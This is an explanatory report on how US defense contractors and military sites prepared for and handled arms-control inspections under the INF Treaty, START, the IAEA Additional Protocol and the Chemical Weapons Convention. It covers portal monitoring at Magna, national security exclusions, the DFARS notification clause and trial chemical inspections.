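The United States had to declare any departing vehicle large enough to hold the first stage of a Pershing II. The driver took it down the portal road to the inspection area, where the inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter, the size of that stage. They could examine larger cargo more closely. American escorts stayed with the inspectors and confirmed their measurements.

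A photograph published by the Federation of American Scientists shows inspectors in anti-static suits examining a rocket motor that had left the plant. Even permitted products had to be inspected if they were large enough, so Hercules couldn't stop inspectors from seeing the outside of its larger motors.

In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum that cut the length limit to 3.25 meters. A 3.5-meter crate, previously under the limit, now exceeded it. The memorandum also covered the number of exits, the patrols and the way the plant had to present missile stages. The company had to follow rules that diplomats could change even after it had built to meet them.

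The United States also had a reason to treat the Soviet inspectors well. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues at Magna, and the American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Utah on their trips home to see for themselves. If the escorts at Magna had been petty about access or living conditions, the Americans at Votkinsk could have expected the same. This helps explain why the US government offered the inspectors a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court, though the treaty required the Soviet side to pay for it.

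### Why it suited a classified plant, and what it missed

In portal monitoring, inspectors check the size and shape of whatever leaves a site. A Pershing II stage was far too big to smuggle out by hand, and it was useless as a weapon until it left the plant. Inspectors could therefore verify most of what the treaty required from outside, without seeing propellant recipes, casting methods or test results. They also watched every departure, whereas inspectors who enter a random sample of rooms can miss a violation by chance.

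The main exposure came from the large motors leaving the plant. Inspectors who count them for several years can estimate the plant's production rate, even if the treaty doesn't limit those motors.

The treaty allowed each side to install an X-ray machine. The Americans installed one at Votkinsk because they had to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20 inside a closed canister. The Soviet Union kept its right to install one at Magna but chose not to use it, which was fortunate for Hercules because X-rays could have revealed the cavities inside its motors.

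The X-ray machine also caused the most serious dispute over portal monitoring. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent three missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Federation of American Scientists treats this as the major exception to a system that otherwise worked as its negotiators intended. At Magna, weekly meetings between the team leaders were enough to resolve minor disagreements.

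But a guard at the gate can miss a lot. The inspectors would not have detected:

- a banned motor that the plant made and kept inside the fence
- parts small enough to leave by the ordinary exits
- production anywhere else, including the rest of the Hercules complex
- design work, which could leave in an employee's head.

The first of these mattered little while the inspectors were there, because a hidden motor would have had to go past them before it could be used. It would have mattered more after May 31, 2001, when the right to monitor ended and the Russians left.

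### General Dynamics in San Diego

The INF Treaty also let inspectors go inside some former production sites at short notice. One was Air Force Plant 19 in San Diego, where General Dynamics had made launchers for a banned cruise missile.

General Dynamics risked losing business over unclear inspection boundaries before the Senate had even considered the treaty. The launchers came from Building 3, and the company hoped to use Buildings 1 and 2 to make rail launchers for the MX, a long-range missile that the treaty didn't cover. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State, Defense Depts. Differ on Soviet Plant Inspections*, State Department officials thought that only Building 3 was open to inspection, while senior Defense Department officials thought the text covered all three buildings. Senator Pete Wilson warned President Reagan that if the Defense Department was right, the Air Force couldn't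 give General Dynamics the MX work at that site.

George Roos, the division's vice president for human resources, led the preparation. He took Russian lessons and a course on the treaty, sent several key employees to a crash course on Soviet affairs, and wrote a detailed plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* describes the Soviets' visit.

At 3:30 a.m. on July 3, 1988, the Pentagon called to give the company its four hours' notice. The Soviet team landed at 6:30. Its leader spoke no English and the officer who met him spoke no Russian, so Roos greeted the leader in the little Russian he had learned.

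After a one-hour briefing, the ten inspectors went through the plant with tape measures, clipboards and scales. On this and later visits they split into two or three groups, so the hosts needed enough escorts for each. The inspectors could look only at objects within dimensions set by the treaty. If they wanted a box opened and the company refused, an American took two photographs of it with a Soviet-owned instant camera, and the pictures went into the inspection report, giving both governments a record of the refusal.

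Few employees were at work that day because it was a holiday weekend. The next two inspections took place during production, so they are better evidence that a working plant could handle an inspection.

About 100 people took part in each inspection, counting the Soviet team, American officials and company staff. General Dynamics housed and fed the visitors in trailers and a tent in a parking lot, and declined their request for vodka. Roos worried that a single diplomatic incident would cause trouble for everyone, so he decided to treat the inspectors as distinguished guests.

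Other sites rehearsed for inspections. The On-Site Inspection Agency's escorts took part in mock exercises in April and May 1988. At Martin Marietta's plant in Middle River, Maryland, which had made launchers for an older Pershing missile, officials held mock inspections and briefed more than 4,000 employees before the Soviet team came in August, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

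During a dry run at Redstone Arsenal, an Army missile depot in Alabama, a Soviet reporter asked where the nuclear warheads were. The colonel in charge of the Pershing program replied that the treaty didn't cover them and that he was "not obliged to discuss them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*. Staff need to know exactly where a treaty's limits lie to give an answer like that with confidence.

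### What START added at contractor plants

START, in force from December 1994, created a second American site for portal monitoring, the Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah, which assembled the Peacekeeper (formerly called the MX). The reason was again reciprocity, since START's portal monitoring applied to mobile long-range missiles and the United States never deployed any. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American negotiators designated the Peacekeeper as a mobile type and marked out a "final assembly area" at a Peacekeeper plant to persuade the Soviet Union to accept monitoring of its own plants.

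Russian inspectors never moved in at Thiokol's Promontory plant, but for more than six years the company had to plan for the possibility that they would. Their right to monitor the plant lapsed on April 27, 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that Peacekeeper production had ended, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*.

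START also introduced suspect-site inspections to check that a plant was not secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages. The two sides agreed on the list of sites in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States* lists the American ones as Aerojet's plant in Sacramento, Hill Air Force Base in Utah and Hercules Plant No. 1. Each side could make 15 visits a year to suspect sites and to sites whose declared data it wanted to check, but no more than two to any one place.

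START was a big change for Hercules. Under the INF Treaty, the Russian inspectors at the plant's gate could not go in, but under START a separate team could enter to look for large missile stages. START had detailed rules on covered objects, containers and buildings, and its size criteria limited what inspectors could look into. They could not look inside a locked filing cabinet, for example, but they might be able to look inside a large crate.

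By early 1995 Hercules had a program manager, Jerry Anderson, in charge of carrying out the START treaty. He was expecting a visit to the company's Tekoi test range on the Goshute reservation, where it had tested motors for submarine missiles, according to the Deseret News report *Russians to check out n sites including Utah*. The range was included in the first round of START inspections even though little remained there except shipping and storage buildings. Lieutenant Colonel Bill Irby, who ran the On-Site Inspection Agency's Utah office, expected Russians at the main Hercules complex from mid-May. That fits the treaty's timetable, which allowed suspect-site inspections from May 19, 165 days after the treaty took effect.

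Contractors could also get advice from the Pentagon's readiness program. The military held its own rehearsals. Rehearsals have to overcome some resistance from the host's own side. Brigadier General Gregory Govan, by then director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, said that the idea of even the American Army and Air Force visiting a submarine base had been "anathema" until mock inspections began a couple of years earlier.

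### What it cost, and whether secrets leaked

The Defense Department reimbursed General Dynamics after its inspections. Hercules's spending is harder to establish. GAO found the cost of carrying out the INF Treaty difficult to identify because agencies didn't always account for it separately and left out the pay of full-time military staff.

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated that START would bring one-time costs of $410 million to $1.83 billion, spread over five to ten years, and recurring costs of $100 million to $390 million a year, starting in the treaty's first year. The office cited continuous monitoring of key production plants as one of the two main reasons START would cost more than the other agreements it studied. It made these estimates before negotiators had finished the treaty, and it included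 American inspections abroad as well as hosting at home. The Russians' decision to stay away from Promontory probably saved some of the money.

Intelligence officials were nervous about the visits. In the Los Angeles Times article *Increase in Espionage Feared*, one said the FBI would have agents "hanging from the rafters" whenever Soviet inspectors came to San Diego. Neither the article nor the published accounts of Magna identify anything the inspectors stole. This is only weak reassurance, because the government would have had good reason to keep a loss quiet, and an inspector who noticed something useful might have left no trace.

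There is better evidence that inspectors learned things they hadn't come for. According to the Congressional Research Service, participants in START inspections said that both sides picked up useful information about weapons, facilities and procedures that had no direct connection to the treaty's limits. Most START inspections were at military bases. The participants regarded this extra information as a benefit because it eased suspicion, but a contractor protecting an unrelated program would regard it as a security risk.

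### New START and the end of inspections

New START, which took effect in February 2011, dropped portal monitoring. Instead, each side had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a missile left its production plant. Inspectors could later check the missile's serial number at a base.

The United States could accept the end of its monitoring at Votkinsk partly because it had spent 15 years counting Russian missiles. Russia was also adding only six or seven mobile missiles a year, compared with dozens a year in the 1980s. Critics objected that nobody would independently count new missiles as they left Votkinsk, and that Russia supplied the serial numbers itself. The change was welcome to American contractors, who had hosted inspectors largely so that Americans could monitor Soviet plants. Once Washington gave up that monitoring, it no longer had to offer an American plant in return.

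With New START, preparation moved to the bases. In 2010, before the Senate had approved the treaty, DTRA inspectors held a mock inspection at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. They examined three B-52 bombers, their weapons and several empty hangars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The empty hangars were worth including because real inspectors also check that spaces meant to be empty are empty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *New START Inspection & Escort 101*, a set of official slides, shows that training for American teams included a treaty course and a mock inspection at Barksdale.

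Russia made 17 inspections in the United States during New START's first 11 months. Both countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The State Department later found that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing to allow inspections, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, as Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reported. By the time the treaty expired in February 2026, no American base had hosted a Russian team for almost six years. The contractors' plants had gone far longer without a visit, and many of the people who had prepared for Soviet inspectors in 1988 had probably retired.

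## When inspectors can be kept out altogether

The missile treaties fixed in advance which American plants inspectors could enter. In nuclear inspections, the United States kept a wider power, called exclusion, which lets it decide alone that a place or an activity is off limits. Inspectors under managed access can still measure a shrouded motor, but they cannot examine anything in an excluded building.

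### The national security exclusion

Both American agreements with the IAEA, the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, exclude activities of "direct national security significance". *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019) defines these as any current or former Defense Department activity associated with military, national security or homeland defense capability or intent. Its examples include intelligence and weapons research, but also training, supply, maintenance and staffing. The word "direct" does little to narrow this definition, since even a warehouse of army boots would arguably qualify as supply.

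The definition covers any space the department leases, funds or uses, even if the department doesn't own it, so a contractor's own laboratory can qualify. The exclusion can also cover a site with no defense work if its closeness or connection to a defense activity could give inspectors access to that activity. It does not apply to US government property abroad, where the US government has to rely on its agreements with the host country.

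The Department of Defense describes the exclusion as a "unilateral right", and the IAEA has no vote on its use. Six bodies can invoke it for their own security interests: the departments of Energy, Defense, Commerce and State, the CIA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Inside the Pentagon, the military service or defense agency whose activity is at risk makes the finding, and the nuclear treaty manager collects these findings and passes them to the rest of the government. The company that occupies the building has no formal part in the decision.

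The Pentagon's policy is to use managed access "to the maximum extent possible" during any IAEA visit and to exclude inspectors only where managed access won't protect the activity. But the same policy excludes the IAEA from all the department's own sites of direct national security significance, and the department declares none of its own activities under the protocol. The preference for managed access therefore matters mostly at places that the IAEA has some reason to visit and that have defense work nearby, such as a contractor's plant that does both commercial nuclear work and military work.

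Managed access also has a stricter aim here than in chemical inspections, because the Pentagon's nuclear policy requires it to deny inspectors all access to the protected activity. If officials take that requirement literally, they will invoke the exclusion fairly often.

### Why the review has to come before the visit

The IAEA can ask for complementary access with 2 to 24 hours' notice. The shorter period applies when its inspectors are already at the site for another reason. The Department of the Air Force warns that ordinary security arrangements may not be adequate at such short notice. Two hours might be enough to cover some equipment and lock up some papers, but not to consult every military program with work in the building and agree on what to exclude.

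The Pentagon therefore tries to make this decision while the government is drafting its declarations, the lists of nuclear activities that it gives the IAEA. Civilian agencies collect reports from companies and laboratories, and the nuclear treaty manager sends the proposed entries to the military services and defense agencies, which have 60 days to approve each entry or ask for its removal. The yearly update is due at the IAEA by May 15 and has to go to Congress first, so the review needs to start by mid-March at the latest.

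The Pentagon can still exclude an activity afterward:

| When the Pentagon acts | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the declaration goes to the IAEA | 60 days | The activity never appears on the list |
| After the IAEA has received it | No fixed period | The activity becomes off limits, for a set time or indefinitely |
| During a short-notice visit | 2 to 24 hours, occasionally less | American officials refuse access on the spot |

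Early exclusion is also the most discreet, because an activity that never appears on a list attracts no attention, while inspectors who are refused at a door learn that there is something behind it.

The host team works by consensus, and its Defense Department members must withhold their agreement if they think managed access will fail. The question then goes to more senior officials. If those officials haven't settled it by the deadline, the Department of Defense instructs its members to keep the inspectors out until they do. The United States then has to explain the refusal.

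Some visits are hard to predict even with a careful review. The IAEA can ask the United States to confirm that an American company received nuclear equipment that another country reported exporting. It may then want to see the equipment, so a contractor that bought just one specialized component from abroad could attract inspectors.

### What the contract clause requires

The Pentagon can't review a declaration properly unless it knows about nearby defense work, and contractors often know first. To get this information, the department proposed a contract clause in August 2008 in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; U.S.-International Atomic Energy Agency Additional Protocol* (2008). The final rule appeared in the Federal Register (2009) on January 15, nine days after the protocol took effect.

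The clause, numbered 252.204-7010, belongs to the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's own contracting rules. It goes into contracts for research and development or for major weapons programs, if they involve fissionable or other radiological material or technology directly related to nuclear power. DFARS's *Requirement for Contractor to Notify DoD* (2009) contains the full text, which works as follows:

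1. A company finds that it must report any of its activities to the Commerce Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under the protocol.
2. It immediately writes to the program manager named in its defense contract, with a copy to the contracting officer. The letter explains where the defense work is in relation to the reportable work, and whether the two are or will be close enough for an inspection to reveal the defense work.
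3. The program manager either orders a security assessment or justifies an exclusion in writing to the service's treaty office.
4. If there is an assessment, the Pentagon gives the company at least 30 days' notice and the credentials of the people coming, and the company must let them in and cooperate.
5. The Pentagon tells the company whether it found vulnerabilities, whether the site needs more security, and whether an exclusion will apply.

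If the Pentagon applies an exclusion, the company must not admit IAEA inspectors. If it doesn't, the company must use managed access to protect the program. The company must include the same terms in any subcontract to which the protocol applies.

DFARS's *National security exclusion* requires officials to consider former activities as well as current ones, presumably because an old test cell or a contaminated floor can still reveal what someone did there.

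The final clause also forbids the company from delaying its report to Commerce or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission while it waits for the Pentagon's answer. The 2008 proposal had no such sentence. This rule prevents a slow program manager from making the United States late with its declaration, but it also means the company may have sent its report before the Pentagon has looked at the site.

Suppose a company tests pump seals for commercial uranium enrichment plants. In the next building it develops parts for a small reactor under a Navy contract, and upstairs it builds radar antennas for the Air Force. On January 5 its lawyer realizes the seal work is reportable. The company writes to the Navy's program manager that day and files its report with Commerce later in the month. Even if the Navy replies at once, its assessors can't come before February 4. They find that inspectors could reach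 the seal laboratory by a back entrance without passing the reactor work, so the Navy decides managed access is enough.

Nobody has written to the Air Force, because the antenna contract has nothing to do with nuclear material and so doesn't contain the clause. The Air Force has to notice the company's address itself when the proposed declarations come up for review. This is a weakness in the clause, because the people running programs with no nuclear connection are the least likely to be thinking about nuclear inspectors. A sensible security officer would tell every military customer, whether or not its contract requires it.

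The clause seems to affect few companies. In 2008 the Pentagon expected 300 notifications a year, each taking about an hour's work. A 2024 notice in the Federal Register put the number at 10. The first estimate was probably too high, though the number would also be low if companies were overlooking the clause.

### Whether the clause survived the 2026 rewriting

In November 2025 the protocol rules were still in the part of the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) on protecting classified information in industry. The Pentagon then began rewriting the whole supplement. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) describes two phases. The Pentagon first issues "class deviations", memoranda that tell contracting officers to use new text in place of the published rules, and later makes the changes permanent through formal rulemaking.

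The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists the deviation for Part 204, where the clause belongs, as dated February 3, 2026. It took effect on February 17, according to the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 4*.

It is unclear whether the clause is still prescribed. DFARS's *Contract clause* (2026) shows that the published supplement still prescribed it after an update on May 7, but the deviations override the published text. The Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* moves the rules on classified information in industry into a new part, but not the protocol section. That section may remain in the revised Part 204, or the Pentagon may have dropped it.

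The clause is still formally in force, but contracting officers may no longer be putting it into new contracts. Companies whose existing contracts contain it are still bound by it. The exclusion doesn't depend on the clause. The Air Force's March 2026 instruction still applies the Pentagon's 2019 policy, and companies must still report to the civilian agencies. If the clause is no longer used, the Pentagon would lose its early warning from contractors and rely more on the yearly review.

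### Chemical inspections: a presidential veto and a ban on exporting samples

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the nuclear exclusion, but Congress created something similar in the 1998 law implementing it. The law, as published on govinfo, allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The President must use this power consistently with the goal of eliminating chemical weapons.

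This is a low threshold. The President needs to find only a possible threat, and the section doesn't require the government to try managed access first, offer other evidence or explain the refusal to the OPCW. But only the President can use this power, so a Navy program manager who wants inspectors kept out of a contractor's plant would have to persuade the White House, probably within a few days.

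There is no public record of a President denying a chemical inspection under this section, but a denial might not appear in the public record. The law requires a yearly report to Congress with such details as the number of inspections, the number of inspectors the United States has barred and any claims of lost trade secrets. It does not require the report to include denials, and the report also has a classified version. Still, a flat refusal would have angered the country or organization that asked for the inspection and would have been difficult to keep quiet.

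A denial would very likely violate the convention. Managed access limits a host's duty to provide access but doesn't cancel it. The convention also forbids reservations to its articles, and under general treaty law a country can't use its own legislation to justify failing to perform. The President could therefore act lawfully under US law and still put the United States in breach of the convention. Having the power is not itself a breach, since a President can choose not to use it.

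The ban on exporting samples is less flexible, because the law gives the President no choice about it. No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory outside the country for analysis. The Senate made this ban a condition of approving the convention in 1997, and Congress repeated it in the 1998 law.

The ban is valuable to a contractor. The hypothetical propellant plant can limit the results reported from an on-site test of its pond water, but a foreign laboratory could keep the leftover sample and retest it years later with better instruments.

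But the convention allows inspectors to send samples off-site when they think it necessary, requires at least two approved laboratories to analyze them, and lets the head of the OPCW choose the laboratories. The United States has approved laboratories, so the ban on sending samples abroad doesn't rule out off-site analysis. However, the results would come from laboratories in the accused country, and other governments might not believe them. Having OPCW staff watch the work and keep the samples under seal would help, but most governments would find a Swiss or Finnish result more convincing.

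### The price of ratification, or a shelter for violations

The case for a right to exclude inspectors is that partial inspection is better than none. Governments can decline to join inspection agreements, and legislatures tend to ask what foreigners will be able to see. The Senate approved the Additional Protocol in March 2004 with two conditions and eight understandings. One condition required the President to certify that rules on excluding inspectors and on managed access would be in force. Without the right to exclude, the protocol would probably have failed in the Senate, and the IAEA would have had no complementary access in the United States.

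However, a country that can exempt its own sites from inspection can use the exemption to hide violations as well as to protect legitimate secrets. A government hiding a forbidden program would naturally put it in a military building and cite national security. If the United States claims the right to keep such a building closed, it will have difficulty objecting when other countries do the same, and inspectors could lose access to the sites that most need inspection.

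In the nuclear case, the exclusion is defensible because it denies the IAEA little that it needs. The United States is a recognized nuclear weapon state, so its weapons program is not a violation for the IAEA to detect. The country accepted safeguards largely to show others that it would share the burden. Countries without nuclear weapons can't copy the exclusion because the standard protocol they sign offers them only managed access.

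That answer doesn't work for chemical weapons. The convention imposes the same ban on every member, so a closed building in the United States could hide the same violation as a closed building anywhere else. And since the veto comes from an ordinary domestic law, any other member's parliament could pass a similar one. The veto wasn't strictly a condition of ratification either, because the United States joined the convention in April 1997, a year and a half before Congress created the veto. The sample ban comes closer to being such a condition. A defender of the veto could reply that it was needed to pass the 1998 law, and that without that law inspectors had no clear way into private plants.

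The best remaining defense of the veto is that everyone would know the President had used it, and many governments would assume the United States was hiding a violation. If the site complied with the treaty, a President would therefore nearly always prefer managed access, and would keep the veto for a case in which any access would do grave damage. In such a case, a country with no lawful way to refuse might stall, cheat or leave the treaty.

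This is plausible, but it depends on refusals staying rare. If several large countries refused inspections every few years for what turned out to be innocent reasons, a refusal would stop looking suspicious, and a violator could refuse with little risk. Managed access already protects most of what an honest host needs to hide, so the veto adds protection in only a few cases, while giving every other member a precedent for refusing. On balance, the nuclear exclusion seems a reasonable bargain and the chemical veto a poor one.

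Timing is another reason to treat nuclear exclusions differently from vetoes of challenge inspections. Officials make most nuclear exclusions during a routine yearly review, before anyone has raised a suspicion about the site. A President would have to veto a challenge inspection just after another country had made an accusation, when a guilty government would most want to refuse and other countries would be least likely to believe an innocent one that did.

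## What trial and real inspections have shown

No country is publicly known to have requested a chemical challenge inspection in the United States, so no President has needed the veto. Most of what is known about such inspections comes from rehearsals, in which governments sent their own officials to inspect their own sites, and a little comes from routine inspections since 1997.

Any trial or real inspection tests whether the host can keep its secrets and whether the inspectors can learn enough to judge compliance. A host can easily protect its secrets by denying access, but this can leave the inspectors without the evidence they need.

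### Britain's practice inspections

Governments began rehearsing while they were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Conference on Disarmament (1989), the Geneva body where the talks took place, published reports on these early trials:

| Trial | Site | Inspectors | Time on site | What the host had to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, October 1988 | Ammunition depot of 20 square kilometers, over 200 storage buildings | 4 | 2 days | Ordinary military information |
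| Britain, March 1989 | Ammunition depot of 4 square kilometers, fewer than 20 storage buildings | 5 | 2 days | The same, plus areas that the organizers pretended were sensitive |
| West Germany, February 1989 | One production unit in a large chemical works | 5 | 1 day | Trade secrets |
| United States, February 1989 | One plant in a chemical complex | 6 | 2½ days | Trade secrets |

At the first British depot, the inspectors could go anywhere and have any case of ammunition opened. The hosts prepared more thoroughly at the second. They covered displays, briefed all the staff and gave the inspectors only a schematic plan of the site. They answered questions openly, but only on chemical weapons.

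The inspectors put seals on every gate before accepting a tour. They then picked buildings and ammunition at random, took soil samples and checked the drains against a chart. Afterward they said they had gotten the information they needed.

The depots' secrets were less well protected. The visits revealed the layout of the sites, the types of ammunition, the rough size of the stocks, the design of the stores and the bases' procedures. British officials had expected this and suggested moving sensitive stock around after an inspection, though perhaps only a large depot would have room to do that. They had chosen these depots because neither was particularly sensitive, but the size of a depot's ammunition stocks would still interest a foreign army.

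It's hard to tell how much the extra preparation helped, because the second depot was much smaller and had one more inspector, and the British report doesn't separate what each visit revealed.

The officials also looked for a way to prove that a shell isn't chemical, but every method had a drawback. Reference handbooks might be classified and wouldn't be conclusive. X-rays might expose the weapon's design and could miss some powders. Firing the shell required a range, and cutting it open with a small explosive charge was dangerous.

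They also worried about timing because they found that a depot could ship out considerable quantities of ammunition in 48 hours. They suggested sending an advance party to seal the site. The final treaty can give an undeclared site more than twice that time, although inspectors watch the exits for most of it.

Britain finished six practice inspections in two years, all at government-owned sites, defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The later inspections included those at the two nuclear sites where the hosts tried random selective access. The team that couldn't work out the purpose of the components building included a nuclear scientist, according to Cooper.

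That is the best evidence from any of the trials that preparation can protect a serious secret. But the scientist was inspecting their own government's site. A foreign expert could have compared notes afterward with people who had satellite pictures and informants' reports.

The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a 25-page paper given to the conference, analyzes the six inspections. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists Britain's later reports on two joint inspections with Germany and on trials at civil chemical plants.

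### The Akzo trial and its cost

The American trial, at an Akzo plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, rehearsed a routine inspection rather than a challenge inspection. The plant made a flame retardant that can also be used to make nerve agent. Lewis (1989) reported in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* that such exercises also helped private industry get used to official inspectors.

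Two of the six inspectors concentrated on the records. In about three hours they traced the main raw material through 1988, from delivery to finished product. They spent another eight hours checking whether the main reactor's daily logs gave the same total. The recorded production matched the company's declaration within the 1 percent allowed for weighing errors. At a plant that makes 1,000 tons a year, that margin would be 10 tons.

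Other inspectors measured tanks and took samples. They wiped pumps, walls and beams because residue there can show what a plant made before the inspection.

The team found four discrepancies, all with innocent explanations. For example, workers had started a batch in one year and finished it in the next, which distorted the annual figures. The company had also declared its capacity using average instead of maximum production rates. A plant that keeps a note explaining such discrepancies could avoid an awkward conversation with real inspectors.

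The trial was a weak test of whether a plant could protect confidential information, because two of the inspectors worked for Akzo and the government's inspectors had agreed to treat everything they saw as confidential. Drawings and operating procedures stayed at the plant, but the inspectors took some calculations based on confidential data with them for their report. The American government concluded that a real inspection would require a company to disclose "substantial amounts of proprietary information".

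Akzo's costs were about $10,000 (somewhat under $30,000 in today's money), mostly for its managers' time. The whole exercise cost about $100,000, including more than a year of planning with the chemical industry.

A defense contractor should expect to pay more than Akzo did. Akzo agreed to the date three weeks ahead, adjusted its production schedule to suit the visit and made no special physical preparations. It didn't have to cover equipment, reroute visitors or consult military customers. The American report warned that without full cooperation between the plant and the inspectors, some operations might have had to slow or stop.

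### Could false books have fooled the inspectors?

The American officials didn't think a good match between records and declarations proved much. A company could run its equipment "off the books" and record it as idle, or keep two complete sets of records, one real and one false. They concluded that visits alone couldn't provide assurance about how much a plant had made, and proposed tamper-resistant instruments that would keep measuring between visits.

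West Germany was more confident after using much the same method. Its government concluded that inspectors could virtually rule out significant manipulation at a big chemical company, because so many documents depend on one another, but did not claim the same for small firms. Yet the inspected plant had ten times the capacity needed for the declared chemical and made about 30 other products in the same unit, which left plenty of room for undeclared work.

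The American view is more convincing, partly because the German hosts let inspectors read the receipts for a purchased ingredient but hid the supplier's name. The name was an ordinary trade secret, but hiding it removed one of the better checks on falsified books. The plant would have trouble forging its supplier's own sales records, and inspectors can't ask to see those records without knowing who the supplier is.

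The German hosts protected their recipe more cleverly during sampling. Inspectors mixed the samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulfur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. Management said the samples should contain none of these, so any trace would have been a warning, while a clean result would reveal nothing about the process. The mixture showed no sign of the most dangerous chemicals.

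The same test would be much less useful at the hypothetical propellant plant. Many solid propellants contain chlorine, so a sample from legitimate production could set off the warning.

### Why a successful trial proves less than it seems to

West Germany also tried a challenge inspection at an air force ammunition depot in August 1989. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) concludes that inspectors could dispel suspicion "with a fairly high degree of certainty" by combining random checks with experts' judgments about indirect signs, and that the host would not have to disclose anything sensitive.

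France held its first such trial in June 1990, at an army depot that was "not particularly sensitive", according to the bulletin that carried Cooper's article. It concluded that it needed to hold more. Starting with easy sites is sensible for a government that is still learning, but many of the early results therefore provide little information about a plant with several classified programs.

The larger problem is that the hosts had no violations to hide. The organizers at Akzo planted no anomalies, and the British report on the first two depots describes no hidden chemical shells for the inspectors to find. A team that declared every site clean without inspecting it would have been right each time.

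These trials therefore show that an honest host can often satisfy inspectors, but they don't show whether inspectors would detect a violation. To test that, the organizers would have to hide mock violations at only some sites, without telling the inspectors which ones.

Hosts learned more from the trials about how to behave. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the 2002 workshop described by Tucker that inspectors grew suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt they were being led. Walker advised hosts to meet the inspectors twice a day to discuss problems. A host who doesn't know an answer should find it, because a wrong guess is worse than a delay. This advice about unknown answers is useful to a contractor whose security officer can't know what happens in every building.

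### Real inspections since 1997

By about 2001 the OPCW had made more than 1,050 initial and routine inspections worldwide, at chemical weapons sites and commercial plants. Its inspectors first visited a Defense Department destruction plant at Tooele, Utah, in June 1997, and later completed initial inspections at all of the department's declared sites.

The OPCW had made 28 routine inspections in Britain by June 1999, 19 of them at current or former defence sites (Hansard, 1999). Those 19 were fairly similar to what an inspection of an American contractor would be. A defence minister told Parliament that all 28 had been successful.

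There seems to be no public record of a confirmed theft of secrets by OPCW inspectors at a British or American site. As at Magna, this is only weak reassurance, because hosts may miss a loss or keep quiet about it. If one inspection in five gave away a secret and hosts noticed one such loss in ten, there would still be a 57 percent chance that they would notice no losses in 28 inspections.

Companies may also be reluctant to tell customers that a recipe has leaked. The clean record is therefore better evidence that inspections can go ahead without open disputes or obvious damage than that nothing has leaked. Even this conclusion applies mainly to declared sites, whose staff knew inspectors might come and what they would check.

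### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

In the convention's first five years, no member requested a challenge inspection, according to Tucker, and none is publicly known to have done so since. Yet the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay.

In April 2018 the United States and its allies attacked sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons program. The Pentagon acknowledged that Syria probably still had some ability to carry out chemical attacks after the strikes. Paul Walker of the environmental organization Green Cross International asked why the United States hadn't requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines that question.

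Tucker suggests several reasons for not requesting an inspection, including politics and the need to protect intelligence sources. A government may also fear that the accused country will request an inspection in return. If that happened to the United States, inspectors could arrive at a defense contractor's facility, so concern about contractors' secrets may be one reason Washington hesitates to request inspections.

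The procedure may have gone unused because it deters violations, or because governments thought it too risky or unlikely to find anything. Syria is evidence against deterrence, because it seems to have kept a chemical capability while any other member could have asked for an inspection.

No one has requested a challenge inspection, so none has yet exposed a contractor's secrets, but this doesn't show that the protections work. Nobody has seen how an American judge would treat a request for a criminal warrant based on another government's accusation, or whether a plant's customers could agree on a route while hostile inspectors waited outside.

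Trial inspections can't fully replace that experience, partly because they have been small. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland had also held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW staff taking part. But according to Tucker, all the trials until then had used teams of about ten people, and a major site could need many more. The scenario for the 2002 workshop assumed 30 inspectors at a 700-acre chemical complex.

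A larger inspection team makes verification easier but also makes it harder for the host to protect sensitive information. Each group of inspectors needs its own escorts who know what each customer wants hidden. Ten inspectors might split into two groups and 30 into six, and a plant with 200 employees may not have enough suitable people for six sets of escorts on a Sunday.

### How readiness is kept up now

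Britain was still holding exercises after the convention took effect, including one in June 1999. In the United States, the Air Force's March 2026 instruction requires challenge inspection training events focused on particular activities every two years and events focused on the timetable every three years.

Every three years, the Department of the Air Force must hold an event at a contractor-operated site and another outside the continental United States. If it rotated the contractor event among six plants, each would host it only once every 18 years. By then, many of the people who took part in the previous exercise would have left.

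The base assistance team that would fly to an inspected site gets more regular practice. To qualify, its members take a course, complete computer-based training, pass an examination and take part in at least one exercise. They must then attend a training session and retake the examination every year, and continue to take part in both kinds of exercise.

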